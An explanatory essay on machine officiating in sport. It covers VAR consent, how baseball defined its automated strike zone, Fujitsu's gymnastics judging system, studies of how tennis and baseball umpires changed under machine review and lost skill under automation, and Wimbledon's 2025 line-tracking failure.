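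European football moved the other way in July 2026, when UEFA's 55 national associations agreed with IFAB and UEFA to limit VAR to clear mistakes that affect matches, according to Vetogate's *الاتحادات الأوروبية تتفق مع يويفا وإيفاب على تقليص تدخل الـ VAR* (2026). UEFA then published an online guide with more than 100 clips to show fans and referees when a VAR should intervene (*UEFA's 'Clear Line' Platform Tackles VAR Confusion*, 2026). Fans could at least learn the standard, although they still had no vote on it.

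### Minorities and silent supporters

One weakness of consent as a test of legitimacy is that a majority may agree to leave mistakes uncorrected when others bear the consequences. Suppose 19 clubs scrap VAR because their supporters want to celebrate freely, and the twentieth is relegated because of a goal that everyone watching at home could see was offside. The other clubs' agreement does little to justify that outcome to the relegated club.

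The clubs could reply that none of them knew in advance who would suffer, so they all accepted the same risk. This reply is good if mistakes are more or less random, but much weaker if referees tend to favour home teams or famous clubs, because the clubs that benefit would then be voting to keep their advantage.

Protesters may also speak for fewer people than they seem to. YouGov found that 18% of regular Premier League viewers wanted to scrap VAR, 68% wanted to keep it with changes, and 12% were happy with it as it was. The Premier League has cited similar findings from its own research, according to GB News' *VAR blasted as football fans call for system to be scrapped* (2026).

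The FSA and YouGov surveys asked different people different questions, which may explain why YouGov's figures seem to contradict the FSA's 75.7%. The FSA asked whether fans supported VAR overall, so someone who wanted a better version might well have answered no. Its respondents had chosen to take part, and half of them went to more than 15 home games a season. YouGov offered reform as an option and asked people who watched matches fairly regularly. It sampled only 434 such people, according to *Fewer than one in five Premier League fans want VAR scrapped*, but random error of about four points either way can't explain a gap this large.

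Both results are probably about right for the people they describe. Most viewers want VAR in some form, and most committed matchgoers dislike its current form. There is a good case for giving matchgoers' views extra weight on delays and celebrations, since these affect them most. It is harder to see why their views should count for more on whether a club gets the penalty it deserves.

Supporters have also changed their minds about VAR. In 2017, before English football had it, 74.6% of fans in an FSA survey favoured video referees for game-changing decisions. By 2023, almost two thirds opposed VAR, according to The Independent's *Almost two thirds of football fans oppose use of VAR, survey finds* (2023). A vote of supporters in 2017 would very likely have approved the system they now reject. Consent means more if people can withdraw it after seeing how the system works, but English supporters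 never had a vote on VAR.

Fans had no vote on goal-line technology either, yet 93% of those in the FSA survey wanted to keep it. The referee receives its decision almost instantly. Among the viewers YouGov surveyed, about 80% thought VAR worked well for confirming whether the ball had crossed the line and 58% thought it worked well for offside, but 58% thought it worked badly for penalties.

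## Whether there is a fact for the machine to report

Supporters may like goal-line technology so much partly because nobody disputes what it has to detect. Both sets of fans would agree before the match that it is a goal if the whole ball crosses the line. They would probably never agree on how hard a push has to be to deserve a penalty, and a better camera would not settle the question. A machine's accuracy can settle an argument only if people already agree on the ground truth, meaning the fact or standard that makes a ruling right.

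The rulebook defines baseball's strike zone, so there seems to be a fact for the machine to report, as there is with the goal line. But Major League Baseball still spent seven years working out what its machine should measure.

### Deciding what a strike is

Wang and colleagues studied the end of this process, between December 2024 and December 2025. Besides the eleven fans, they interviewed seven league executives who had worked on ABS. They also watched it in use at spring training and in the minor leagues, attended two umpire training camps, and searched the archives of the Baseball Hall of Fame. They did not formally interview any players or umpires, so their account of how those groups reacted comes mostly from executives and the press.

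Baseball began without a strike zone. Pitchers were supposed to throw balls that batters could hit, but a team that was ahead could waste time until dark by throwing unhittable ones. Umpires started calling balls and strikes in 1864 to stop this. The zone was therefore meant to mark where a batter could reasonably hit the ball, and the sport has redefined it several times since. The present wording dates from 1996.

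The rulebook defines the strike zone as a box standing on home plate, and a pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through any part of it. But the same rulebook makes the umpire's judgement final. Umpires have never called quite the zone it describes, and the league's machine doesn't either.

| Feature | Rulebook | Versions the league tried | Version now in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in the batter's stance | Based on height (2019), 56% of height (2021), 51% (2022), based on stance (2023) | 53.5% of standing height |
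| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batter's stance | Based on height (2019), 28% of height (2021), 27% (2022), based on stance (2023) | 27% of standing height |
| Width | Home plate, 17 inches | 17 inches (2019), 19 inches (2020) | 17 inches |
| Shape | Box over the whole plate | Box (2019), flat plane at or near the front of the plate (2021) | Flat plane at the middle of the plate |

The league stopped using the batter's stance to set the strike zone because its tracking system could not reliably find the top of the rulebook's zone. The system had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder. In 2023 the league tried adding eight inches to hip height, then went back to using standing height, so a batter who crouches no longer gets a smaller zone.

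The league chose the percentages for their effect on the game, so nobody could have found the current top of the zone, 53.5% of a batter's height, by measuring batters more carefully. The league wanted a zone that would produce more action, meaning fewer strikeouts and walks. For a batter six feet tall, the top of the zone was 40.3 inches from the ground in 2021 and 36.7 inches in 2022, and it is now 38.5. The highest and lowest of these settings differ by more than the width of a ball. Shrinking the zone reduced strikeouts but increased walks, and the league settled on a version that reduced strikeouts slightly in testing.

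### The curveball that nobody would believe

In 2019 the league did try the box as written, and players called the resulting zone "unique" and "uncomfortable". They complained most about curveballs, which drop sharply as they reach the plate. Suppose a curveball is falling at an angle of 10 degrees. Over the first half of the plate, a distance of 8.5 inches, it drops

8.5 × tan 10° ≈ 1.5 inches

A curveball that clips the bottom of the three-dimensional strike zone by half an inch at the front of the plate is an inch too low by the middle. The rulebook makes this pitch a strike, but umpires nearly always called it a ball. An executive told Wang and colleagues that umpires had warned the league that if they called such a pitch a strike, the dugouts would go crazy and "nobody's going to believe it". The league replaced the three-dimensional zone with a flat plane and later moved the plane back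 to the middle of the plate, where most of these curveballs miss.

Players objected to the machine when it followed the written rule, and the league won them over partly by making it follow the rule less closely. This is a problem for the view that accuracy earns acceptance. A defender could reply that the real standard was always the zone that umpires called, so moving the plane where the machine judged pitches made it more accurate. That is fair, but it means somebody has to choose the standard before anyone can measure the machine's accuracy.

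Since 2025, Korea's baseball league has set the top of its strike zone at 55.75% of a batter's height, which for a batter 182 centimetres tall is about four centimetres higher than in America. The same pitch could therefore be a strike in Korea and a ball in America, even if both machines tracked it perfectly.

American fans did not seem to mind that ABS enforced a different strike zone from the rulebook's. Early in their interviews, Wang and colleagues noticed that fans still praised it for getting calls "correct", and they made this puzzle the centre of their study.

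### Whether the machine becomes the rule

Wang and colleagues conclude that "enforcement technology itself constitutes what the rule is". They compare ABS to the umpire in an old joke who insists that pitches are nothing until he calls them. They also note that many cities with speed cameras fine only drivers who exceed the posted limit by several miles an hour, so the limit in practice is the camera's threshold.

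Players do have to live with the operational rule, the rule as the machine applies it, but ABS can still make mistakes. It couldn't if whatever it called were the rule. Suppose somebody enters a batter's height as 6 feet 2 inches when he is 6 feet tall. The top of his zone rises by about an inch, and ABS starts calling strikes on pitches above the correct limit, 53.5% of his true height. Everybody, including the league, would call those rulings wrong. They could tell because they can check the calls against the operational rule, which the league has published.

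People can criticise the operational rule too. The American league kept changing its zone because people complained, and Korea's league has also listened to players about its zone. Those complaints would make no sense if players had no idea of a proper strike apart from the machine's. A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that the operational rule replaces the written one in play. Wang and colleagues might be content with that, since their main practical advice is to ask how people experience a system as well as how closely it follows the written rule.

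Following this advice would have revealed the curveball problem, but it probably wouldn't reveal that a camera had slipped by half an inch, so somebody also has to measure where the ball went.

Baseball has the advantage of an operational rule short enough for anyone to read. Players could argue about the top of the zone because the league could tell them where it was. By contrast, Wang and colleagues point out that when a machine-learning model enforces a rule, the model is in effect the rule, and it may not apply that rule the same way every time.

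The other explanations of acceptance need a ground truth too. A margin of error is a distance from a true value, so it has no meaning until people agree on what they are measuring. An appeal needs a standard for deciding whether the second ruling is better than the first. Consent is different because people can create the standard by agreeing on it. In baseball, umpires, players and the league gradually settled on a strike zone they could all tolerate, and only then could precise cameras resolve their arguments. Gymnastics is harder because much of what judges mark has no exact boundary that a camera could detect.

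### How judges score a routine

A gymnast's score has two main parts. The difficulty score, or D score, adds up the values of the hardest elements in the routine, usually eight, and gives credit for how the gymnast varies and combines them. Two judges work it out separately and then must agree on it. The execution score, or E score, covers artistry as well as execution. It starts at 10, and judges deduct a tenth of a point for a small fault and a full point for a fall. Several judges mark execution independently, and the organisers discard the most extreme marks and average the rest.

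Leaving out penalties such as stepping over a line, the final score is

S = D + (10 − d)

where d is the average of the deductions that count. At the 2025 World Championships in Jakarta, Kaylia Nemour of Algeria had the highest score in women's qualifying, 15.533 on the uneven bars, according to FIG's *Newsletter* (2026). (FIG is the International Gymnastics Federation, now also known as World Gymnastics.) Her D score was 7.1 and her E score 8.433, so her deductions averaged 1.567.

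Coaches can ask for a review of the D score, the part closest to a matter of fact, but not the E score, which depends most on opinion. In Jakarta they made 12 inquiries about the 529 performances in women's qualifying, and officials changed three scores.

### From joints to a ruling

JSS, Fujitsu's support system for judges, locates a gymnast's joints. *Paradoxical Tensions Related to AI-powered Evaluation Systems in Competitive Sports*, by Mazurova, Standaert and colleagues, describes an early version in detail. That version scanned the gymnast with lasers at about two million points a second and calculated the distance to each point from the reflected light. Software then found the joints in this cloud of points. More recently, R&D World has described a system that builds its 3D models from high-definition camera images.

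Once the software has the joint positions, angles are a matter of geometry. To find how far a gymnast is bending at the hip, let u be the line from the hip to the shoulder and v the line from the hip to the knee. The angle θ between them satisfies

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A straight body gives an angle of 180 degrees, and a body folded at a right angle gives 90. The system recognises each element the gymnast performs by comparing the whole sequence of positions with stored models. It can also detect deviations from the ideal that match particular penalties, according to *Gymnastics Judge's Helper*.

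The angle is a physical fact, but the ruling also depends on how the rules are written. When the system was being designed, the sport's rulebook, the Code of Points, used words such as "straight" and "slightly bending", which judges could interpret differently. Fujitsu and the federation had to start writing a more precise version with exact angles, turning a written rule into an operational one as the baseball league had.

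A clarification from the federation in February 2026 illustrates the difficulty. It concerns a dismount from the uneven bars in which the gymnast somersaults backwards twice. The dismount is worth 0.4 points with the body stretched and 0.3 with it folded at the hips (a pike). To get the higher value, the gymnast must stay stretched for "the majority" of a certain part of the somersault. A machine would need to know what angle counts as stretched, and whether "the majority" means most of the time or most of the rotation. These can differ because a body spins faster when it folds.

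### From automated scoring to a second opinion

In 2017 the federation and Fujitsu announced on ACN Newswire that they had agreed to develop "real-time judging support" that would be consistently fair and accurate. According to Mazurova and colleagues, the system, JSS, was originally meant to identify mistakes, work out the deductions and show a final score. At the time, Fujitsu was concentrating on difficulty and hoped to help with execution later.

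JSS spread from four apparatus in 2019 to all ten at the 2023 World Championships in Antwerp (Fujitsu, 2023). But in Jakarta two years later, people still awarded the execution marks in the women's event, which used JSS mainly to help the Superior Jury, the senior officials who oversee the judging. For the first time, the supervisor on floor exercise could also use it to review elements before submitting the D score. The women's technical committee found this valuable and recommended giving supervisors on every apparatus the same access.

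JSS had therefore become a second opinion on whether a gymnast had completed an element. This is a much smaller role than automated scoring, but it is probably the one the machine is best suited to. One judge told Mazurova and colleagues that officials had accepted an inquiry on the rings after the system showed a difference in angle too small for the eye to see.

The federation's president, Morinari Watanabe, wants to go further. In October 2026 he told The Athletic that he hoped to use AI in judging at the 2028 Olympics to reduce mistakes, according to Life.ru. The following month, Rick McCharles, a coach who runs the site Gymnastics Coaching.com, quoted him in *Watanabe* (2026) as saying, "Our dream is to have no judges". The federation and Fujitsu had earlier said they did not plan to replace the judges. McCharles would rather have computers measure height, distance and angles, and have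 people judge artistry.

### The vaults in Rotterdam

The 2026 World Championships in Rotterdam showed that the credit for a vault can depend on the gymnast's body angle. Officials gave Canada's Ellie Black less credit for a vault than she expected. In *Summing-up Apparatus Finals* (2026), McCharles blamed the women's technical committee and problems in the written Code. He added in *Fujitsu devaluing Body Position* (2026) that Black and Carlos Yulo of the Philippines had both vaulted as they normally did and expected credit for it. He asked whether the federation should change how much of the flight gymnasts must hold a position for, since they have to bend their knees to land.

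McCharles supports the Fujitsu project, but he wrote in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026) that officials had downgraded stretched and piked positions that judges had accepted only weeks before. He called this "unethical and unfair". He also thought the software was still limited because it could not analyse curved lines of the body. If it joins the shoulder, hip and knee with straight lines, it could register an arched back as a bend at the hip, even though the hip is not folded.

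McCharles is one observer, and he only assumed that JSS was behind the stricter rulings. But Hardy Fink, a very experienced judging expert, was also worried. He left Rotterdam with a long list of concerns about how officials had used the system and sent them to the federation's decision-makers in November, according to *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026).

If McCharles's assumption is right, officials in Rotterdam started enforcing the written rule more exactly than before, on gymnasts who had built their vaults around what judges used to accept. Baseball had done the opposite with the curveball, changing the machine's rule to match the calls players were used to. Even if the measurements in Rotterdam were perfectly accurate, the gymnasts could reasonably complain that nobody had told them the standard was about to change.

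### What judges, coaches and gymnasts expected

Mazurova and colleagues interviewed 52 people between 2019 and 2021, including 20 international judges, 11 gymnasts and eight coaches. Most expected the machine to be more accurate than people. They also had good reasons to want help. One judge estimated the job could require eight to ten decisions a second, and another described working 14 hours a day. Several people thought judges marked more harshly in the morning. Gymnasts also received no official explanation of their scores, and a recording of every angle might provide one.

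Yet some of them worried that the machine would be too exact. One judge imagined it denying credit for an element because an angle was 44.9 degrees instead of 45, when a person would have let it pass. The machine would have to be very precise to make that distinction reliably. If the shoulder is 50 centimetres from the hip, misplacing it by one millimetre can change the angle by more than a tenth of a degree.

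A coach suggested allowing a margin, such as 10 degrees, but thought this would weaken the case for using a computer. A margin would also only move the cutoff, and a gymnast who was 10.1 degrees out would feel just as unfairly treated. For execution faults, the federation could avoid this by making the deduction grow gradually with the angle. That would work less well for difficulty, because a gymnast either gets credit for an element or doesn't.

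Allen, Fenton and Parry, in *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring System Implementation*, interviewed nine people, including judges, coaches and gymnasts. Nearly all had seen or suffered an injustice in judging, and most thought the system was worth the money. But six of the nine doubted that it could judge every aspect of the sport, especially artistry, and five feared that gymnasts would lose their individual flair and become "robots". Yet most did not expect the system to change how gymnasts train, and if they were right, it is hard to see how the flair would disappear.

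Many judges in the larger study feared losing their jobs. Some added that top judges also teach other judges and advise gymnasts in their own countries, and would stop if they no longer had major championships to work towards. Judges also worried about cost: one from a small federation said the federation could not afford the system, and another asked how anyone would bring it to Africa.

Unequal access to JSS matters more if its exact angles are hard to find. A baseball club can mark out the strike zone for practice using only two percentages and the width of the plate. If gymnasts can learn what JSS counts as a stretched body only by training with it, rich national federations are buying knowledge of the rules as well as equipment. The international federation could remove much of this advantage by publishing the angles, which would cost it very little.

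Both groups of researchers did their interviews before JSS covered every apparatus, and Mazurova and colleagues found that judges knew fairly little about how it worked. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what people expected than of how they would react to using it. The worry about exactness has held up best, since people made much the same complaint in Rotterdam.

### Measuring an angle and judging a performance

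Artistry can be partly measured. On floor exercise, women must include a dance passage whose purpose is "to create a large flowing and travelling movement pattern". Under the clarification of February 2026, judges refuse credit if the gymnast stops, poses, takes walking steps or makes small jumps off two feet. A machine could probably learn to detect all of these. But a gymnast could avoid them all and still dance stiffly, and very few gymnasts fail the existing checks. In Jakarta's qualifying round, only one of 115 failed to get credit for the passage.

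Execution marks also have no fixed scale. The average E score on floor was 7.418 at the 2023 World Championships and 6.166 in 2025. The gymnasts may have performed worse or the judges may have become stricter, and a new edition of the Code had also come into force. The averages alone do not show which of these caused the drop. A camera could show whether knees were more bent in 2025, but not how many points judges should deduct for a bent knee.

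The federation could instead define a good performance as one that a panel of expert judges would mark highly. Averaging the judges' marks already comes close to this, and the definition would give a machine something definite to predict. The machine would then be reporting the judges' taste, along with any bias that most of them shared. It would also have the least evidence to work from when a gymnast did something beautiful that no panel had seen before.

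## What machine review does to the people it reviews

Officials may judge differently once a machine can correct them. A gymnastics judge who expects software to measure every angle might watch more carefully, or might relax and rely on the software to catch mistakes. If officials do change, the number of calls a machine reverses is a poor measure of its effect, because the machine also influences calls that nobody reviews.

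Austin Hedges, a catcher with ten years in the major leagues, expected machine review to make baseball's umpires more careful. "There's accountability to it, and it's going to help them get better," Hedges said in Jomboy Media's *An ABS Scorecard*. Economists worry about free riding, which here would mean that umpires make less effort because the machine will correct their mistakes. The evidence from tennis fits neither prediction very well, because umpires there seem to have made about as many mistakes as before, but of different kinds.

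### Tennis umpires call more balls in

Hawk-Eye's cameras were already recording at some tournaments in 2005 and 2006, before players there could challenge calls. Researchers can therefore use the same tracker to measure umpires' accuracy with and without review.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, used these records to argue that umpires made 8% fewer mistakes once review began. Using a model of how people allocate attention, they also estimated that umpires' dislike of being overruled by a machine made them care twice as much about wrongly calling a ball out. In a more cautious revision of November 2026, they found no clear change in overall accuracy and left open why umpires changed their calls.

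The revision covers 698 men's singles matches, 109 without review and 589 with it. The tracking data did not include the umpires' calls, so Almog and colleagues inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out and the players hit at least three more shots, nobody had called it out. The researchers checked their method against video of 43 matches.

The change was largest on the closest balls. When a ball landed out by less than 20 millimetres, umpires wrongly called it "in" about 25% of the time without review, and 8.6 percentage points more often with it. When a ball landed in by less than 20 millimetres, they wrongly called it "out" 4.1 percentage points less often with review. Each change falls just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, but the difference between them is significant if balls up to 40 millimetres inside the line are included.

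Umpires had good reason to prefer calling close balls in. If an umpire calls an out ball in and a player successfully challenges the call, the point ends as it should have. But if an umpire calls a good ball out, the rally stops and the players can't resume it from the same position. If the machine reverses the call, the umpire must replay the point or award it to the challenger, which may well anger one of the players.

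Umpires' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. They called later close balls in more often after the machine had reversed an "out" call and less often after it had reversed an "in" call, but the second reaction was about nine percentage points weaker per reversal. A leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Embarrassment may have played a part, as the researchers argued in the 2024 version, but an umpire who has just seen that a ball was in may also have learned something about where balls land.

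There is little sign that umpires were free riding on machine review. Across all balls within 100 millimetres of the line, their error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. It fell more clearly on shots other than serves, from 13.6% to about 11.3%, but rose by 7.3 points from 31.9% on serves landing within 20 millimetres of the line. If umpires had been making less effort, they should have made more mistakes on other balls too. They also couldn't count on review to correct their mistakes, since players' challenges corrected only about a third of wrong "in" calls and a fifth of wrong "out" calls.

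The study can't prove that review caused the shift, because it mostly compares earlier tournaments with later ones. The researchers didn't know who the umpires were, and anything else that made umpires more willing over those years to call balls in would look like an effect of review. The official said that training and the pool of umpires had stayed stable. But when Almog and colleagues kept only the tournaments observed both with and without review, the contrast across the line fell from 14.5 points to 10.2, and they could no longer rule out chance.

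### When one mistake is worse than another

This shift could make review more or less valuable, depending on how serious each kind of mistake is. Almog and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake on balls that landed within 100 millimetres of the line.

| Per 100 close calls | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umpires' mistakes without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
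| Umpires' mistakes with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| Mistakes corrected by challenges | 2.09 | 1.35 | 3.45 |
| Mistakes left standing | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

If umpires went on calling as before, review could be expected to leave 10.20 mistakes standing per 100 close calls. It left 9.02, which is better than expected if all mistakes are equally bad.

The answer can change if they are not equally bad. Let a be the cost of a wrong "in" call that stands and b the cost of a wrong "out" call that stands, and suppose that reversing a call costs nothing. The organiser would expect review to save

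1.89a + 1.79b

per 100 close calls. Given how umpires really behaved, it saved

1.50a + 3.36b

The real saving is smaller than the expected one when a is more than about four times b. Nobody has much reason to value tennis calls that way, but most people think convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one. If review made judges in criminal courts slightly readier to convict, it could do harm even if they made fewer mistakes overall.

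Reversals can also do harm. If replaying a point is as bad as leaving the mistake alone, correcting it brings no benefit, and review is useful only if it leads umpires to make fewer mistakes in the first place.

At the time, Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 a week for each court. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and reversals are free, the system was worth that price only if each mistake cost at least $1,645. An organiser who ignored umpires' reactions would have calculated $2,174. These figures come from raw counts that don't adjust for differences between tournaments, so they are more useful as an illustration of the reasoning than as an estimate of Hawk-Eye's value.

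### Baseball umpires move their strike zone

Baseball umpires were used to being graded by cameras after games. Since 2026, players have also been able to get a call reversed within seconds, in front of the crowd.

Lee and colleagues, whose data covered 141 umpires over twelve seasons, wanted to separate where an umpire draws the edge of the strike zone from how consistently the umpire applies it. Take d as the distance in inches by which a pitch falls inside the machine's edge, a as the distance by which the umpire's own edge lies outside the machine's, and s as a measure of how blurred the umpire's edge is. Leaving out their adjustments for the game situation and other factors, the chance of a strike call is

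P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + a)/s))

If s is one inch, a pitch one inch inside the umpire's edge has a 73% chance of a strike call, and a pitch one inch outside has a 27% chance. If s is half an inch, the chances are 88% and 12%. An umpire who sees pitches better or concentrates harder should have a smaller s, while one who has only become stricter with pitchers will have a smaller a but the same s.

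In 2026, the edges of the strike zone that umpires called moved towards the machine's by more than the trend of the previous eleven seasons predicted. This happened at the bottom and both sides, but not at the top. Umpires also became a little more consistent, but only about as much as the earlier trend predicted. Most of the new effect therefore seems to be a change in where umpires drew the zone.

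Pitchers lost strikes as a result. On pitches just outside the machine's zone, umpires called strikes 33% to 51% less often than the 2015–2025 average, depending on the type of pitch. They did not generally get better at recognising strikes just inside the zone, and on changeups, a slower pitch, they wrongly called these strikes balls 36% more often. The Ringer's *A Complete Taxonomy of MLB’s ABS Accidents* (2026) reported in May that a slightly smaller, lower zone had increased walks and, with them, scoring.

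This study can't show that the threat of challenges caused the change either. Every umpire came under the system at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The league also introduced a new official strike zone that season, and conscientious umpires would have moved towards it even if nobody could challenge them. Lee and colleagues allowed for the new definition in their model, but they accept that the new zone, the review system or both could have caused the change.

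Challenges also put uneven pressure on umpires. The fielding side challenges more of the bad calls against it than the batting side does, so an umpire who wrongly calls a ball is more likely to be publicly overruled than one who wrongly calls a strike. An umpire who wanted to avoid being overruled would lean towards calling strikes when unsure.

Umpires did lean towards strikes in 2026. Near the edge of the zone, they called strikes on 25% of the standard fastballs that missed it, and balls on only 15% of those that touched it. But from 2015 to 2025, when players had no challenges, they called strikes on 42% of the fastballs that missed. The uneven pressure can't have caused the lean, which began before challenges, but it may help to explain why umpires didn't tighten their zone all the way to the machine's edge.

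The pressure on umpires also varied around the strike zone. Front Office Sports (2026) reported that the vast majority of challenges in the first four days of the season involved pitches below the zone, which umpires crouching behind the catcher find harder to follow. The bottom of the zone was also one of the places where umpires' calls shifted most.

### A correction wears off by the next game

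Lee and colleagues also studied what umpires did after individual challenges. They compared calls after a reversal with calls after a challenge the umpire had won, within the same game. When the machine had changed a ball to a strike, the umpire became more likely to call strikes, mainly near the edge where the mistake was. When it had changed a strike to a ball, the umpire seemed to become less likely to call strikes, but this result could be due to chance.

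Neither adjustment was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect. Players choose which calls to challenge, and the pitches behind reversed and upheld calls may differ, so the comparison isn't a proper experiment. Still, it suggests that umpires learn less from reversals than Hedges hoped.

Umpires may get too few corrections to learn from. Players leave most wrong calls unchallenged, so an umpire sees only a little over two reversals in an average game, and those are a poor sample of the umpire's mistakes.

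American umpires have long favoured whoever is behind in the count, as Korea's umpires did before 2024, and machine review has not ended the habit. Green and Daniels, in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, analysed more than a million calls from 2009 to 2011 and found that, with two strikes on the batter, the chance of a strike call in the corners fell by as much as 19 percentage points. In 2026, umpires' strike zone was still largest with three balls and no strikes, and smallest with two strikes and no balls. The zone had shrunk in both situations, which brought it closer to the machine's zone in the first but may have taken it further inside the machine's zone in the second.

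Star players, however, lost some of their advantage. Batters often voted into the All-Star Game used to get a smaller strike zone than other batters, but the gap narrowed in 2026. Star pitchers used to get a larger zone, and their advantage seems to have shrunk too, though the evidence for pitchers is weaker.

### Referees and the home crowd

Football referees show favouritism towards home teams, possibly because of the crowd. *Bookmakers' mispricing of the disappeared home advantage in the German Bundesliga* (2020) describes research showing that referees add more time at the end of a match when the home team is losing than when it is winning. A video assistant works away from the stadium's noise, so VAR ought to reduce this kind of bias.

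Video assistant referees (VAR) seem to have partly reduced home bias, according to studies that Lee and colleagues cite. A partial reduction is about what one would expect, because a video assistant can question a penalty for the home team but not the amount of time the referee adds.

Isolating VAR's effect is difficult. Home teams win more often partly because visitors have to travel and play in an unfamiliar stadium, so a fall in home wins after VAR arrives doesn't prove that referees have become fairer. The pandemic also complicates comparisons over time. When German matches resumed in empty stadiums in 2020, referees' bias towards home teams disappeared, possibly because no home fans were there to pressure them. Including those matches in a study's VAR seasons could make an effect of the empty stadiums look like an effect of VAR. A comparison over the same seasons between leagues that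 adopted VAR and similar leagues that didn't would be more convincing.

### Umpires who stop making the calls

In all these cases, officials still made the original decision. Full automation takes that task away, and umpires may get worse at it. This could matter if they move to a league without the machine, or if the machine breaks down.

*Essays on Human Capital* (Cho, 2024), an economics dissertation, studied this in baseball's minor leagues. The Florida State League introduced full automation in 2021 and the Pacific Coast League in 2022. Some umpires in those leagues later had to call pitches by themselves again. Cho compared their change in accuracy with that of umpires who had never used the machine, to account for anything that affected both groups equally.

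Umpires' accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points with the machine's help. When they later worked without it, they were 2.0 points less accurate than before they had used it, and 3.7 points less accurate on close pitches. The 2.0-point loss was about the same as the gap between a typical umpire and one in the bottom 5%. Umpires who had worked a full season with the machine were 3.6 points worse in their first game back without it. They improved over the next season but were still about a point worse near its end.

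The strongest evidence that the machine made umpires less accurate comes from 2023, when both leagues at the top minor-league level used full automation from Tuesday to Thursday and human calls from Friday to Sunday. Umpires rotate between positions on the field, so it was close to random who stood behind the plate on the automated days, which makes this much better evidence of cause than a comparison of one period with another. Umpires who had worked with the machine more often were less accurate without it. The loss was about 1.0 to 1.3 points for the middle half of umpires, who had used it in 36% to 50% of their games.

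Cho also tested some other explanations. One was that umpires get rusty when they stop calling pitches, whatever the reason for the break. But minor-league umpires who missed the whole 2020 season because of the pandemic were only 0.8 points worse in their first month back, and soon recovered. They may have kept practising in a way that umpires who had the machine's help did not.

Umpires might also have learned the machine's zone, which from July 2021 was wider and lower than the one they returned to. When Cho graded them by the machine's zone instead, the loss shrank from 2.0 points to 0.9. Some of the apparent loss of skill, though probably not all, may therefore come from umpires still calling the machine's zone.

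The most accurate umpires seemed to lose the most, 4.7 points, compared with 0.9 for the least accurate quarter. Part of this gap is probably due to chance, because umpires who top the rankings in one year have usually been a little lucky, and their accuracy would tend to fall the next year anyway. Motivation also seems to matter. Umpires who had already worked some major-league games lost 1.5 points, compared with 4.9 for those who hadn't. The experienced group were closer to promotion to the majors, where they would have to call every pitch themselves, so they had more reason to stay in practice.

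The damage may have spread to other parts of the job. In the 2023 major-league season, teams asked for video reviews of first-base umpires' calls 44% more often if the umpire had used the machine the year before, and video officials overturned more of those calls. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on balls and strikes, because the umpires who had used the machine were also younger and less experienced, and Cho had no record of how they had done at first base before using it.

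The machine did help umpires in one way. While it was making the calls, they ejected about three fewer players and coaches per 100 games, presumably because there was less point in arguing, but the arguments resumed after it was removed.

Cho's results offer a reason, independent of what players or fans want, to prefer a challenge system over full automation. Under the challenge system, the umpire still has to judge every pitch the batter doesn't swing at, and so stays in practice.

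## What happens when the machine fails, and who may overrule it

Officials who have handed most of their calls to a machine must still take over when it breaks down. On 6 July 2025, in Wimbledon's first year without line judges, the tracking stopped working on part of Centre Court while Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia was playing Sonay Kartal of Britain. The umpire had the power to make the missing call, and Pavlyuchenkova said he knew what it should have been, but he ordered the players to replay the point.

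### Three missed calls on Centre Court

Wimbledon's operators switch the ball tracking off between matches. During the first set of one match, someone mistakenly switched it off on part of the server's side of the court. It stayed off for one game, and the system missed three calls. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, made the first two himself without knowing that the tracking was off, according to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off in malfunction* (2025).

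The third came at 4–4, when Pavlyuchenkova needed one point to win the game. Kartal's backhand landed beyond the baseline, but the system did not call it out, and Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing. Helwerth told the crowd he would check whether the system was running. After a telephone call, he announced that it had been unable to track the point and ordered a replay. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

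Under the rules, Helwerth had to make the call himself if the system didn't, and replay the point only if he couldn't tell where the ball had landed, according to BBC's *'Human error'*. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he had seen the ball land out. If so, he should have given her the game. The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, assumed he had not seen it properly, according to AP's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025).

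Television replays showed the ball out, but the rules gave Helwerth no way to use them. AP's *Wimbledon's shift from line judges to electronic system not seamless* reported that some fans wanted the old player challenges back. Those would have helped little, because they relied on the same kind of ball tracking that somebody had just switched off. A line judge or an ordinary replay would have been much more useful.

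The system was also silent whenever a ball landed in, so Helwerth could not tell from silence alone whether a shot was in or a camera wasn't working, and he depended on other people to warhim of a failure. Under the *Grand Slam Rulebook 2026*, a review official must monitor the system and tell the umpire immediately if it malfunctions. Bolton said that the review official and a Hawk-Eye official should have warned Helwerth, but neither did.

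### What Wimbledon disclosed and changed

The club apologised to both players. It first said the system had been off for a single point, but corrected this later that day. Bolton would not say who had made the mistake or exactly how. She also gave a mixed account of the umpire's part. AP reported that she counted him among those at fault, but Sridhar (2025), in *Tennis-Wimbledon reaffirms faith in technology as umpire in line-calling storm rests*, quoted her as saying that he "acted entirely correctly".

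She was more consistent about the technology, which she said had worked "optimally" throughout. That is true only if the cameras and software are considered separately from the people running them. Players depend on both, because even a tracker accurate to a few millimetres doesn't help them when it is switched off. The club's own statement said that the operators, the review official and the technology needed to work in harmony.

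Wimbledon then removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually. This should prevent the same mistake, but it doesn't ensure that an umpire will find out when tracking stops for another reason. The operators would also have one less way to stop the tracker if it began making false calls during a match.

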